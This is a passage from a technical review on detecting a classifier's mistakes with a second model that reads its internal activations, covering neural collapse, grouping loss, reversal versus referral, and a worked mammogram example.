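The researchers corrected false positives first, then used a separate set of linear filters to correct false negatives (missed pedestrians). The paper gives its results only as curves, which show a clear overall improvement on both test videos. However, correcting false negatives also added false positives at the start of the curves. The researchers inspected these false positives and found that all of them came from mistakes by ResNet-18 itself. The method also can't recover a pedestrian whose patch scores below −0.3.

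A neural detector offers another source of candidates. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, observed that when a traffic-sign detector misses a sign, its convolutional feature maps often still show strong activity at the sign's location. (A feature map is a grid of activations that keeps track of where in the image each one arose.) Their alarm works in four steps:

1. Find the strongly active regions in one chosen feature map, ignoring places where the detector has already reported a sign.
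2. For each region, take the highest activation in each of 4,640 channels, drawn from 33 feature maps.
3. Pass these 4,640 numbers to a small neural network, which classifies the region as a missed sign or an "imposter", meaning an active region with no sign.
4. Raise an alarm for each region classified as a missed sign.

In training, a region counted as a missed sign if its overlap with a labelled sign was at least half of the total area the two covered. The alarm therefore separates false negatives from true negatives, although it takes its input from convolutional layers rather than the penultimate one.

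Rahman and colleagues tested the alarm on Belgian images, including versions with simulated rain and fog. They compared it with a second network that took as input the image regions the detector had rejected. The table gives each method's precision, the share of its flags that are actual missed signs, at the threshold where it catches 80% of the missed signs among its candidates.

| Belgian test images | Alarm using feature maps | Network looking at rejected regions |
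|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.0% | 49.0% |
| Simulated rain | 89.1% | 40.8% |
| Simulated fog | 76.5% | 26.0% |

The alarm's precision on German images, which were not used to train either the detector or the alarm, was 90.8% in normal conditions, 83.0% in rain and 79.3% in fog. Lowering the detector's threshold was a poor substitute for the alarm. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. Reducing the misses in rain and fog to 25% would have required accepting every region that the detector proposed.

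The alarm's precision is near 90%, compared with 12% in the invented example, because it classifies only strongly active regions. Most of the background never produces one, which leaves out thousands of easy true negatives. The test images also contained more than one sign each on average. On a long stretch of road without signs, there would be fewer misses to find and the alarm's precision would fall. The comparison in the table isn't quite even, since the two methods classified different sets of candidates. The 80% covers only missed signs that left an active region in the chosen map, so the alarm catches a smaller share of all missed signs.

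More recent work on driving needs no candidates because it assesses the whole scene. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a detector that finds road users in laser scans. Its best version summarises the activations of two intermediate layers over four consecutive scans and estimates whether the detector has missed any objects in the area ahead of the car, but not which ones or where they are. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only the current scan.

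The detector's own confidence did worse than chance here, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, and therefore have a higher top confidence score.

An AUROC of 0.704 leaves many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 95% of the scans with a miss, the monitor also flags 76% of the scans without one. Since 918 of the 6,019 test scans contained a miss, it flags about 4,700 scans with a precision of 18%, barely above the 15% expected from flagging at random. At a threshold that catches half of the misses, precision is about 27%. Such a monitor might prompt a car to slow down, but it is far from reliable at showing what the detector overlooked. *LFA* (2026) applies the same general approach, known as introspection, to camera-based detectors.

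### The missing four-group study

Searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web up to October 2026 found no study that trains a second classifier on penultimate-layer activations to sort predictions into all four outcome groups. This gap is less serious because the four-group check reduces to two detectors, and evidence about either one bears on the whole check. But of these one-sided systems, only the 2016 pedestrian filters use the penultimate layer, and they cover only positive predictions. There is no comparable result for negative predictions, which include the overlooked calcifications.

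Some studies use other categories. *Why is the prediction wrong?* (2023) trains a second classifier with the labels "good prediction", "weak model" and "data mixed-up". The last two separate mistakes caused by the classifier from those caused by the data, so a false positive and a false negative can share a label. *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025) collects hidden features from several stages of a network, including the fully connected layer before the final classification. The network classifies several emotions, so no single class is the positive one, and the four groups have to be defined separately for each emotion.

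Other recent work uses only two groups. *MetaErr* (2026) trains its second network to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and gives it the original image rather than the primary network's activations. Researchers with a binary classifier could often recover the missing comparison from data they already have. They would only need to keep each prediction with its right/wrong label and report results separately for positive and negative predictions.

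## Why read the penultimate layer?

The secondary classifier could read any layer of the primary network, or even the original image, as MetaErr's does. The argument for the penultimate layer is that training makes the classes easiest to separate there. Early layers respond to small local patterns, while later layers respond to features that matter for the class. An input that is assigned to a class but lacks its usual features should therefore have unusual activations in the penultimate layer. For example, a scratch on a mammogram that is misclassified as calcifications might activate units for brightness and sharp edges but leave a unit for clustered specks near zero, whereas a real group of calcifications activates all of them.

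Experiments support the claims about features and separability well. Whether mistakes look unusual in this layer is less certain.

### How the classes separate with depth

In a convolutional network, a unit in the first layer depends only on a small window of the image. With 3 × 3 filters applied at every pixel, the window is 3 pixels wide after one layer and 5 after two, so covering a mammogram patch 49 pixels wide takes 24 layers. Most networks also merge neighbouring values (pooling), which widens the window much faster. An early unit can respond to a bright speck but not to the way specks are arranged across the patch.

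Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how well each layer separates the classes. They used linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict the true class from one layer's activations while the network stays unchanged. In a ResNet-50 already trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the probes' validation error was 94% after the first of 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The error rose only once, from 76% to 77% at the eighth block.

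Alain and Bengio point out that the training loss directly pushes only the last layer towards linear separability, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Some separability doesn't come from training at all. In a small network for MNIST digits with random, untrained weights, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at the later layers. Good separability alone is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned meaningful features.

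The improvement isn't always steady either. Zhang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Layer Embedding Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a network that labels tissue in three-dimensional liver scans. They trained a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) on the activations at each layer, before and after the convolution. In the early layers, gathering values from neighbouring points improved the forests' accuracy, but the convolution that compressed those values sometimes reduced it.

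All these tests predict an input's class, not whether the network classified it correctly. The output layer puts each misclassified input on the wrong side of a boundary, so the penultimate layer fails to separate the classes for the inputs that the check is meant to find. When the classes are well separated, the network makes few mistakes, but those mistakes may still be hard to recognise.

### Do mistakes look unusual?

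Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, found that they can. Their primary network outlines tumours in medical scans. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The list had 1,536 features, which the researchers call concepts, and each combination used about eight.

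On prostate scans, the network activated fewer concepts, and activated them more weakly, when its outlines failed than when they succeeded. The averages for the two groups were about 1.8 standard deviations apart. In one pair of examples, concepts for regions of the prostate were active in both scans, but a tumour concept was strongly active only in the successful one. If the argument for reading activations is right, we would expect this pattern, in which the network predicts a tumour without the usual signs of one.

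However, a failure in this study is any outline that overlaps too little with the true one, so failures include real tumours with badly drawn edges. Small tumours are harder to outline and occupy less of the scan, which could explain part of the gap. The gap shrank to about 1.2 standard deviations on prostate scans from a different collection.

The signs of a mistake can also disappear before the penultimate layer. In a network where each layer takes its input only from the one before, a later layer can't contain information about the image that an earlier one lacks. Alain and Bengio express this using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

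I(image; later layer) ≤ I(image; earlier layer)

Suppose a patient moved during the mammogram and the blur caused a false positive. Edge-detecting units in early layers would show the blur clearly, but training does not favor preserving that information in later layers unless it helps identify calcifications. If a blurred patch and a sharp one have the same penultimate activations, a secondary classifier that reads only those activations must give both the same score.

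Early layers hold more information, but in a form that is hard to use. The first few layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, output up to a few million numbers per image, and Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 of them for each probe. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has only 2,048 activations, which summarise the whole image. In the invented example, a right/wrong detector has only 360 known mistakes to learn from, so a compact summary is very useful even if it is incomplete.

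### Neural collapse

Long training can remove still more variation from the penultimate layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and continued after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

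- The activations of each class gathered ever more tightly around their average.
- The class averages moved towards equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between them.
- The output layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average.
- The network's prediction became simply the class with the nearest average.

For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). With ten classes this is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.

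Complete collapse would make the check impossible, because every patch that the mammogram network marked as a calcification would have the same activations, whether it was a true or a false positive. In a milder collapse, the activations would still vary, but only along the line between the two class averages. The output weights would point along the same line, so a patch's position on it would determine the softmax probability, and the secondary classifier could learn nothing from the activations that the probability doesn't already show. The activations add information only if they also vary in other directions.

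Networks rarely reach this point on new images. Papyan and colleagues measured collapse on training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the test images. Papyan and colleagues also found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, but the later paper gives several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. It is unclear how far either result applies to the mammogram network, because Papyan and colleagues used only datasets with at least ten classes and equal numbers of training images in each.

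Partial collapse could help or harm the check. Tight clusters make it easy to spot an input that falls between them, but almost impossible to catch one that falls inside the wrong cluster. Most research on this trade-off concerns out-of-distribution detection, and the results conflict.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG-17 network. Layers with more neural collapse tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs (a correlation of 0.77) but worse as a basis for learning new classes (−0.60). *MahaVar* (2026) uses the geometry of neural collapse to detect unfamiliar inputs, and reports that the patterns of collapse appear before training has fully converged.

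*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that detection got worse when a training penalty pulled each class's activations towards their average, an effect known as collapse. Its preferred method measures distances using features from several scales. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes a detector's failure to notice inputs with simple geometric structure to this collapse. Harun and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Haas and colleagues as evidence that collapse helps detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that it hurts.

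Work on ordinary misclassifications is scarcer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, rank unlabelled inputs so that testers find a network's mistakes early. They use the geometry of the output weights to select 30 saved copies of the network from different points in training. For each input, they then measure how much each copy's probabilities differ from those of the finished network:

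difference = ½ × the sum over all classes of |p(copy) − p(final)|

If the finished network gives a patch a 0.73 probability of calcification and an earlier copy gives it 0.43, the difference is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. The ranking combines the average difference with the gap between the finished network's two highest probabilities. Misclassified images had larger differences than correctly classified ones in both networks for which the researchers plotted the differences. The method beat competing methods by 1.5% to 16.6% on a measure of how early the mistakes appear in the ranking.

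These results suggest that many mistakes lie where the boundaries between classes shifted during training. They provide little evidence about whether such inputs stand out in the finished network's activations, because the method uses only outputs. The candidate copies also start from epoch 11 of a 100-epoch run, so many may come from before collapse began.

### Checks that read earlier layers

Two studies from 2020 chose earlier layers because they found that the last ones mostly repeat the output. Aketi, Panda and Roy (2020), in *Relevant-features based Auxiliary Cells for Energy Efficient Detection of Natural Errors*, added classifiers to two hidden layers of a trained network. At each layer they trained one linear classifier per class, using only the feature maps that contributed most to that class. The check then works as follows:

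1. Each of the two layers predicts the class whose linear classifier gives the highest score.
2. If the two layers disagree, the system stops and reports "no decision".
3. If they agree and both are confident, the system accepts their answer and skips the rest of the network.
4. If they agree but at least one is not confident, the system runs the remaining layers. It accepts the final prediction if it matches and reports "no decision" if it doesn't.

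Aketi and colleagues ruled out the first layers because their features are not specific to any class. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they chose layers 7 and 8 because using deeper layers lowered both the share of mistakes caught and the share of correct predictions wrongly flagged. The table compares their results with those from flagging predictions that have a low maximum softmax probability, with both methods wrongly flagging the same share of correct predictions.

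| Data and primary network | Correct predictions wrongly flagged | Mistakes caught by hidden-layer classifiers | Mistakes caught by maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 6.1% | 44% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 44% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 7.7% | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 11.2% | 51% | 63% |

The hidden-layer classifiers caught fewer mistakes in all four cases, but stopping early reduced average computation by 6% to 33%.

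Zhang and colleagues used the random forests from their liver study to follow a false positive through the network. The false finding began to form at layer 8 of the ten hidden layers and eventually grew into a mass. This is one illustrated case, so it doesn't show that layer 8 is a good place to look for false positives in general.

To correct the network's probabilities, the researchers multiplied its final score for each point in the scan by the score from one layer's forest. If the network gives a point a 0.9 probability of being abnormal and an early layer gives it only 0.2, the corrected score is 0.18. Early layers worked best, both for calibration and for telling abnormal tissue from normal. The benefit shrank with later layers, whose forests agreed more closely with the final output. The main experiment used scans from only 20 patients, but a public set of 131 CT scans gave consistent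 results. The best layer still depended on the network's design, and the middle layers worked best when the researchers added connections that skip layers. Multiplying by a probability can't raise a score, so this method can suppress false positives but can't recover a tumour the network missed.

The repetition both studies found near the output is a weaker objection to the penultimate layer than it seems, because both trained their extra classifiers to predict the class. The output layer is already a linear classifier that predicts the class from the penultimate activations, so another one trained on the same activations will usually agree with it. The secondary classifier instead learns from whether past predictions were correct, so it can flag a pattern that often accompanies mistakes even when every layer supports the same class.

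### Comparing layers directly

Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of failure detector on concepts from different depths of their network's image encoder. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which is high only when the detector catches most failures and most of its flags are correct.

| Layers of the image encoder | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Early (1 and 3) | 44.5 |
| Middle (5 and 7) | 50.4 |
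| Deep (9 and 11) | 57.6 |
| All six | 63.5 |

Deeper layers did better, as expected from the argument for the penultimate layer, but all six layers together did better still. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the combination, which had three times as many inputs as any single pair. The choice of detector mattered less than the choice of layers. Replacing the boosted trees with logistic regression lowered the score for all six layers from 63.5 to 59.2. None of the six is the network's last hidden layer, because a separate decoder turns the encoder's output into the tumour outline.

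The exact layer mattered less in a robot controller. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a detector that predicts when OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, will fail at a task. The researchers trained a separate detector on each of the model's 32 layers. Layers in roughly the last third were generally better than early ones, but the best layers were within about 3 percentage points of each other. Averaging the activations of all 32 layers matched or beat the best single layer, with 85.2% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failures and successes) on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones. Studies of language models often find the richest features in intermediate layers, so later layers may not be better in every kind of network.

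In experiments by Chen and colleagues, earlier layers became useful when the training labels were noisy. Boosted trees that used probes at all 17 layers lost little accuracy when 30% of the labels were wrong. Trees that used only the primary network's output probabilities did equally well with clean labels, but with noisy labels their AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the trees that used all the layers.

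Chen and colleagues also measured which inputs the trees used most. With clean labels, the most important were the last layer's scores for the two most likely classes. With noisy labels, the trees made almost no use of that layer and used mainly the second-to-last layer, with some contribution from as far back as layer 12. The researchers suspect that wrong labels affect the last layer most directly. They didn't test the second-to-last layer on its own, so how much of the gain came from the other layers is unknown.

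### When to read several layers

The penultimate layer is a sensible default for an ordinary image classifier trained on mostly clean labels, especially when known mistakes are scarce. Its activations are compact, the network already computes them, and Chen and colleagues' results with clean labels suggest that earlier layers may add little.

Several layers are worth trying when the training labels are unreliable, when many mistakes come from blur or other problems with the image itself, or when the network does something more complex than choosing one class. They are also worth trying when the penultimate layer has nearly collapsed. To test for collapse, a user can compute how much of the total variation in the layer's activations on held-out cases lies within the classes rather than between the class averages. If the share is close to zero, the activations contain little information beyond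 the prediction. The test uses held-out cases because activations can look collapsed on the training images but not on new ones.

Extra layers also add columns to the secondary classifier's table. ResNet-50's four main stages end with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Averaging each channel over the image and keeping all four stages gives 3,840 columns instead of 2,048, but the classifier has no more mistakes to learn from. Where all the layers have the same width, as in OpenVLA, averaging across layers avoids the increase. Another option is to treat the layers as a sequence, as *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* does with five points in ResNet-50.

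The added running time depends mostly on the detector. Ma and colleagues found that extracting concepts from six layers added 3.7% to the time per image, while the full pipeline with boosted trees added 39.7%. The simplest way to choose between the penultimate layer and several layers is to train a secondary classifier on each option and compare the two on the cases set aside for choosing the threshold. The final test cases should not be used for this choice, because picking the better of two results on them would make the check look better than it is.

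## What can the second classifier know that the first does not?

The output layer and the secondary classifier both take the penultimate activations, h, as input. The output layer estimates whether a patch contains a calcification, and the secondary classifier estimates whether that prediction is right. In a two-class network these are the same problem, which limits what the check can add.

### The same problem twice

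Let q(h) be the probability that the true label is positive, given the activations h. Among all patches that would produce these activations, a share q(h) contain a calcification. Once the primary network has made its prediction, q(h) determines the probability of each outcome.

| Prediction | Probability that it is right | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification | P(TP given h) = q(h) | P(FP given h) = 1 − q(h) |
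| No calcification | P(TN given h) = 1 − q(h) | P(FN given h) = q(h) |

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) state the same relation for the whole input instead of h in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a study of classifiers that can abstain.

Given the prediction, q(h) therefore determines the probability of a mistake, and vice versa. Among the positive predictions in the secondary classifier's training table, "TP" means the patch has a calcification and "FP" means it doesn't. Learning to tell these outcomes apart means learning the original task again from the same features.

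If the output layer already outputs q(h), the secondary classifier adds no information. For the patch with a probability of 0.73, the chance of a false positive would then be 0.27, and a perfect secondary classifier would also output 0.27.

### Wrong probabilities in the right order

A network's output probability rarely equals q(h), but many distortions don't change how the predictions rank. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for patches where q(h) is 0.7, and 0.8 for patches where q(h) is 0.6. Both outputs are too high, but predictions for the second group are still more likely to be wrong. As long as a higher output probability always goes with a higher q(h), the output ranks the positive predictions by their chance of error as well as q(h) would. The same holds among the negative predictions.

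Comparisons between the two predicted classes can still go wrong. Suppose the same network outputs 0.3 where q(h) is 0.1. Its maximum softmax probability is 0.7 for that negative prediction and 0.8 for the positive prediction with a q(h) of 0.6. The negative prediction looks more doubtful, although its chance of being wrong is 10% and the other's is 40%. A recalibration curve, which replaces each output probability with the frequency observed on held-out cases, can correct this without using the activations. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that recalibrating, then choosing the threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, gives the best possible decisions from the output probability alone.

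To do better than a recalibrated probability, the secondary classifier has to find patches with the same reported probability but different values of q(h).

### A case where the check helps

Suppose the output layer gives a probability of 0.7 for a patch where q(h) is 0.4. The network predicts a calcification, and its output implies a 30% chance of error when the real chance is 60%. Recalibration would fix the problem if q(h) were 0.4 for every patch given 0.7. But the network might give 0.7 to two groups of patches with different values of q(h).

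| Patches with a reported probability of 0.7 | Number | q(h) | Calcifications | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations typical of scratches | 250 | 0.4 | 100 | 150 |
| All others | 750 | 0.8 | 600 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 700 | 300 |

The network is well calibrated here, since 70% of these patches contain a calcification, so recalibration would change nothing. A second classifier that had learned the difference could flag the 250 scratch-like patches. It would catch half of the false positives, and 60% of its flags would be correct.

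Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the loss that comes from giving such groups the same score, which is called grouping loss. They use this decomposition:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The loss on each of the 1,000 patches is the squared difference between the reported probability and the label (1 for a calcification and 0 for none), and it averages 0.21. The calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is the average squared distance between q(h) and 0.7, which is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. No model that reads only h can reduce the remaining 0.18, so even a perfect secondary classifier could remove only a seventh of the loss.

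Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for such groups in 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used decision trees on the penultimate activations to divide images with similar confidence scores into regions, then measured on separate images how often the predictions in each region were right. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of the ImageNet classes, and recalibration did not remove it. There was little or none on ordinary ImageNet validation images. Similarly, a language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss only on topics absent from its fine-tuning data.

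The method gives a lower bound, so the trees may have missed some differences. Still, the results make sense, because training fits the output layer to these same activations and should leave little more for another model to learn from them on similar data.

### The reversal argument

If the secondary classifier can identify 250 positive predictions that are 60% likely to be wrong, changing them to "no calcification" would correct 150 predictions and make 100 wrong, so the total number of mistakes among the 1,000 patches would fall from 300 to 250. The two classifiers together would then be more accurate than the primary network alone. In a two-class problem where all mistakes are equally bad, any prediction that is more likely wrong than right should be reversed.

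*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Its second model is a loss predictor, which estimates the network's loss on each input. The baseline is the loss that the network's own probability p implies, which for squared error is p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.7. If the loss predictor clearly beats this baseline, it also reveals a pattern of errors in p that can be used to improve the network.

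The scratch-like patches show how. Their expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.33, well above the baseline of 0.21. The difference gives the correction directly:

q(h) − p = (0.33 − 0.21) / (1 − 2 × 0.7) = −0.3

The probability for these patches should therefore be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The formula fails only at p = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whichever label is correct. A secondary classifier trained on outcomes avoids this problem because it estimates the chance of error directly.

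Some networks have a second output branch, trained on the last few layers' activations to predict the loss. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that, in classification, either this branch predicts the loss little better than the network's own probability does, or the main output isn't optimal. They add that the branch may still be useful during training by exposing weaknesses that later training removes. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes an earlier procedure that repeatedly corrects such weaknesses. Each correction lowers the squared loss, but the model becomes more complex.

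Fleming and Daw (2017) reach a similar conclusion about people in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. If the same evidence determines both a two-way choice and the confidence in it, confidence can't fall below 50%, because the person would have chosen the other option. Yet people often notice their own mistakes within moments, which Fleming and Daw attribute to evidence that arrives after the choice or did not contribute to it. The second classifier has no later evidence, so it can judge a prediction more likely wrong than right only if the output layer used h poorly or the decision threshold was not set at one half.

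### Errors that no reader of h can remove

The chance of error for a given h has two parts. With q short for q(h),

P(wrong given h) = min(q, 1 − q) + avoidable error

The first term is the chance of error for the best possible prediction from h. The avoidable error is zero if the network chose the more likely class, and |1 − 2q| if it did not. For the scratch-like patches, the 0.6 chance of error is 0.4 + 0.2. Reversing the network's predictions on these 250 patches therefore removes 250 × 0.2 = 50 of the 300 mistakes in the example. The other 250 mistakes are irreducible given h. The secondary classifier can flag a group of patches with the same activations as doubtful, but it cannot identify which of them are wrong.

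Some of these mistakes are irreducible because the image is ambiguous. A tiny bright speck may be a calcification or noise, and only new evidence, such as a biopsy, can settle which it is. Rabanser and Papernot used disagreement between human labellers as a sign of such ambiguity in photographs. The more the labellers disagreed about a set of images, the less accurate the network was on the predictions it kept after abstaining. Other mistakes, such as those caused by blur that cannot be detected from h, are irreducible only for a model that takes h as its input.

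The check is usually unnecessary for an ambiguous patch. If q(h) is near 0.5 and the output layer fits well, the reported probability is also near 0.5, so the maximum softmax probability already indicates the uncertainty. The check is most useful where the output layer fits badly, for example where it gives a probability of 0.95 but q(h) is 0.4.

A user can look for a bad fit by training a new classifier on the held-out cases to predict the true label from h. If its probabilities on further cases are no better than the primary network's recalibrated output, a check using the same kind of model is unlikely to add much.

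### Fresh labels

One reply to the reversal argument is that the secondary classifier learns from labeled cases the primary network never saw. These labels are useful, but they can also be used to correct the network's predictions. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, corrected a network that classified faces as male or female. They used a simple linear model, the auditor, to find patterns in the network's errors. They searched all the images together, then the predicted positives and predicted negatives separately, because false positives and false negatives may have different causes. The algorithm adjusted the network's probabilities using the strongest pattern, then repeated the search.

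The researchers tried auditors that used different features and compared them with retraining the network's last two layers on the new labels. The table shows the share of test images misclassified in two face datasets, LFW+a and PPB.

| Model | LFW+a | PPB |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Corrected using the network's last-layer features | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Corrected using its second-to-last-layer features | 4.5% | 5.1% |
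| Corrected using features from a separate network | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Last two layers retrained | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Every correction reduced the overall error, and retraining reduced it most. The gain was larger on PPB, which has a more even mix of sexes and skin colours than the original training data, even though only 855 labelled faces were available for the correction. With smaller sets of new labels, correcting the outputs could work better than retraining. On LFW+a, correction using last-layer features lowered the error rate for women from 23.1% to 13.6% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 2.6%.

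With very few labels, flagging predictions is safer than reversing them. If the secondary classifier's training data contains only 25 scratch-like patches and 15 of them are false positives, the true share of false positives among such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Reversing the predictions might therefore add mistakes, whereas an unnecessary flag only takes up a radiologist's time. Recalibration needs fresh labels too, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a small set of them may give a guarantee too weak to be useful.

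### A more flexible model

The output layer is linear, so it may miss a pattern in h that boosted trees could learn. The two linear detectors, one for positive predictions and one for negative, are together also more flexible than the output layer. But if a more flexible model estimates q(h) better, it can replace the output layer.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested several ways of improving six pre-trained language models on 14 hate speech datasets, with different penalties for false alarms and misses. They used each model's embedding, usually its penultimate layer. Boosted trees led to better decisions than recalibration, but so did retraining only the last layer. Retraining that layer adds no flexibility, so fitting the models to new data may account for much of the benefit. The boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as the simplest recalibration method.

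### Inputs beyond h

The derivation doesn't limit the check if the secondary classifier has information that isn't in h. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a network trained on X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses the network may also have a doctor's observations or the patient's medical history. Suppose a scar from earlier surgery often looks like a calcification. The secondary classifier could use a record of that surgery to flag a likely false positive, even if the output layer makes perfect use of h.

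Kim and colleagues' results give some support for outside features. Features from a separate network, an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct face images, gave better corrections than those from the classifier's last layer. The difference was 0.8 percentage points on LFW+a, or about 55 of 6,880 images, and less than two of the 415 people tested on PPB. This reply is sound, but it supports a check with extra inputs, not one that uses only the penultimate layer. If the extra information is available for every case, a new classifier could use it to make better predictions in the first place.

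### Referral instead of reversal

Reversing at one half makes sense only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Take the earlier costs, with 1 for re-reading a patch, 4 for an uncorrected false alarm and 50 for an overlooked calcification. For a scratch-like patch with q(h) = 0.4, the expected costs are:

- keep the positive prediction: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4
- reverse it: 0.4 × 50 = 20
- send it to a radiologist: 1

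Reversing all 250 would remove 150 false alarms but miss 100 calcifications, raising the total cost from 600 to 5,000. With these costs, a radiologist should re-read every patch for which q(h) is between 0.02 and 0.75. A positive prediction should be reversed without re-reading only if q(h) is below 0.02. If no radiologist is available, the best threshold on q(h) for predicting a calcification is 4 / (4 + 50), or about 0.07.

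So a prediction can be worth flagging even when reversing it would be wrong. But the user still needs only a good estimate of q(h) and two cut-offs, and a better primary network could supply both the prediction and the flag. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc and Prusa, 2021) compares three ways of setting the goal: a fixed penalty for each referral, a limit on the error rate among accepted cases, or a minimum share of cases to accept. All three lead to the same strategy, which combines the best possible classifier with a rule for when to refer a case. The paper also gives two algorithms for learning the uncertainty score behind that rule for an existing classifier, so the score doesn't have to come from the primary network.

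### A network that may not be changed

Suppose a regulator has certified the mammogram network in a fixed form. Retraining it would produce a different network, and reversing its answers would change the decisions that the certificate covers. Flagging a case leaves the prediction unchanged and sends the case to a person. The added check might also need approval, depending on the rules.

This is a good practical reason to keep the check separate, although the second classifier still learns nothing that a better output layer could not. Commercial services impose a similar constraint, since Kim and colleagues note that a provider may have little incentive to retrain a model for one group of clients. Their correction can use features from another source, but a check on penultimate activations won't work with a service that returns only predictions, because it needs access to the network's activations.

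### More than two classes

With ten classes, knowing that a prediction is wrong leaves nine possible answers. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", the true probability of "cat" given h is 0.40, and no other class has a probability above 0.10. The prediction is 60% likely to be wrong, but "cat" is still the most likely class. The reversal argument therefore fails, and it makes sense to abstain or ask a person. A right/wrong detector also learns only one probability per case instead of ten, which helps when labels are scarce.

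The check can still be redundant. If the network's class probabilities are correct, the highest one is the chance that its prediction is right. *SCRIB* (2021) notes that this maximum is then already optimal for controlling the overall error rate. When SCRIB's own method rejects a case, it reports the competing classes, which is more useful to the person taking over than a flag that only marks the prediction as probably wrong.

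Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides all the logits by the same number. With two classes, this can't change how predictions rank by confidence within either predicted class, but with ten classes it can. Suppose the top logit for one image is 1 above a single rival, with the other classes far behind, and the top logit for another image is 3.3 above all nine rivals. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.37, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

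Such changes seem to help only slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but had little effect on how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest learning a confidence score from hidden activations, as the second classifier does, but they did not include one in this comparison.

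## How well do detectors trained on activations find wrong predictions?

Published detectors that use a network's activations mostly reach AUROCs between about 0.85 and 0.95 on ordinary misclassified images. Some papers' main figures are higher because they also count other faults, such as corrupted images. Nearly all the studies sort predictions only into right and wrong, so their results don't show whether false positives are easier to find than false negatives.

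### Tracing a score back to individual units

Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, trained their detector on conductance, which measures how much a unit contributed to the predicted class's score. An activation shows only how strongly the unit responded, while conductance also reflects whether that response raised or lowered the score.

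The calculation starts from a blank image, with every pixel at zero, and turns it into the real image in ten equal steps. For each unit,

conductance = sum over the ten steps of (sensitivity of the class score to the unit × change in the unit's activation)

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the score for the real image minus the score for the blank one, apart from a small approximation error. The conductance of a feature map is the sum of its units' conductances.

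The calculation is much simpler in the penultimate layer, because the score's sensitivity to a unit is that unit's output weight. In the three-unit mammogram network, the activations are 1.2, 0 and 2.0, and the "calcification" weights are 1.5, −1.0 and 0.4. If a blank image leaves all three units at zero, their conductances are 1.8, 0 and 0.8. These add up to 2.6, which is the patch's score of 2.4 minus the blank image's score of −0.2.

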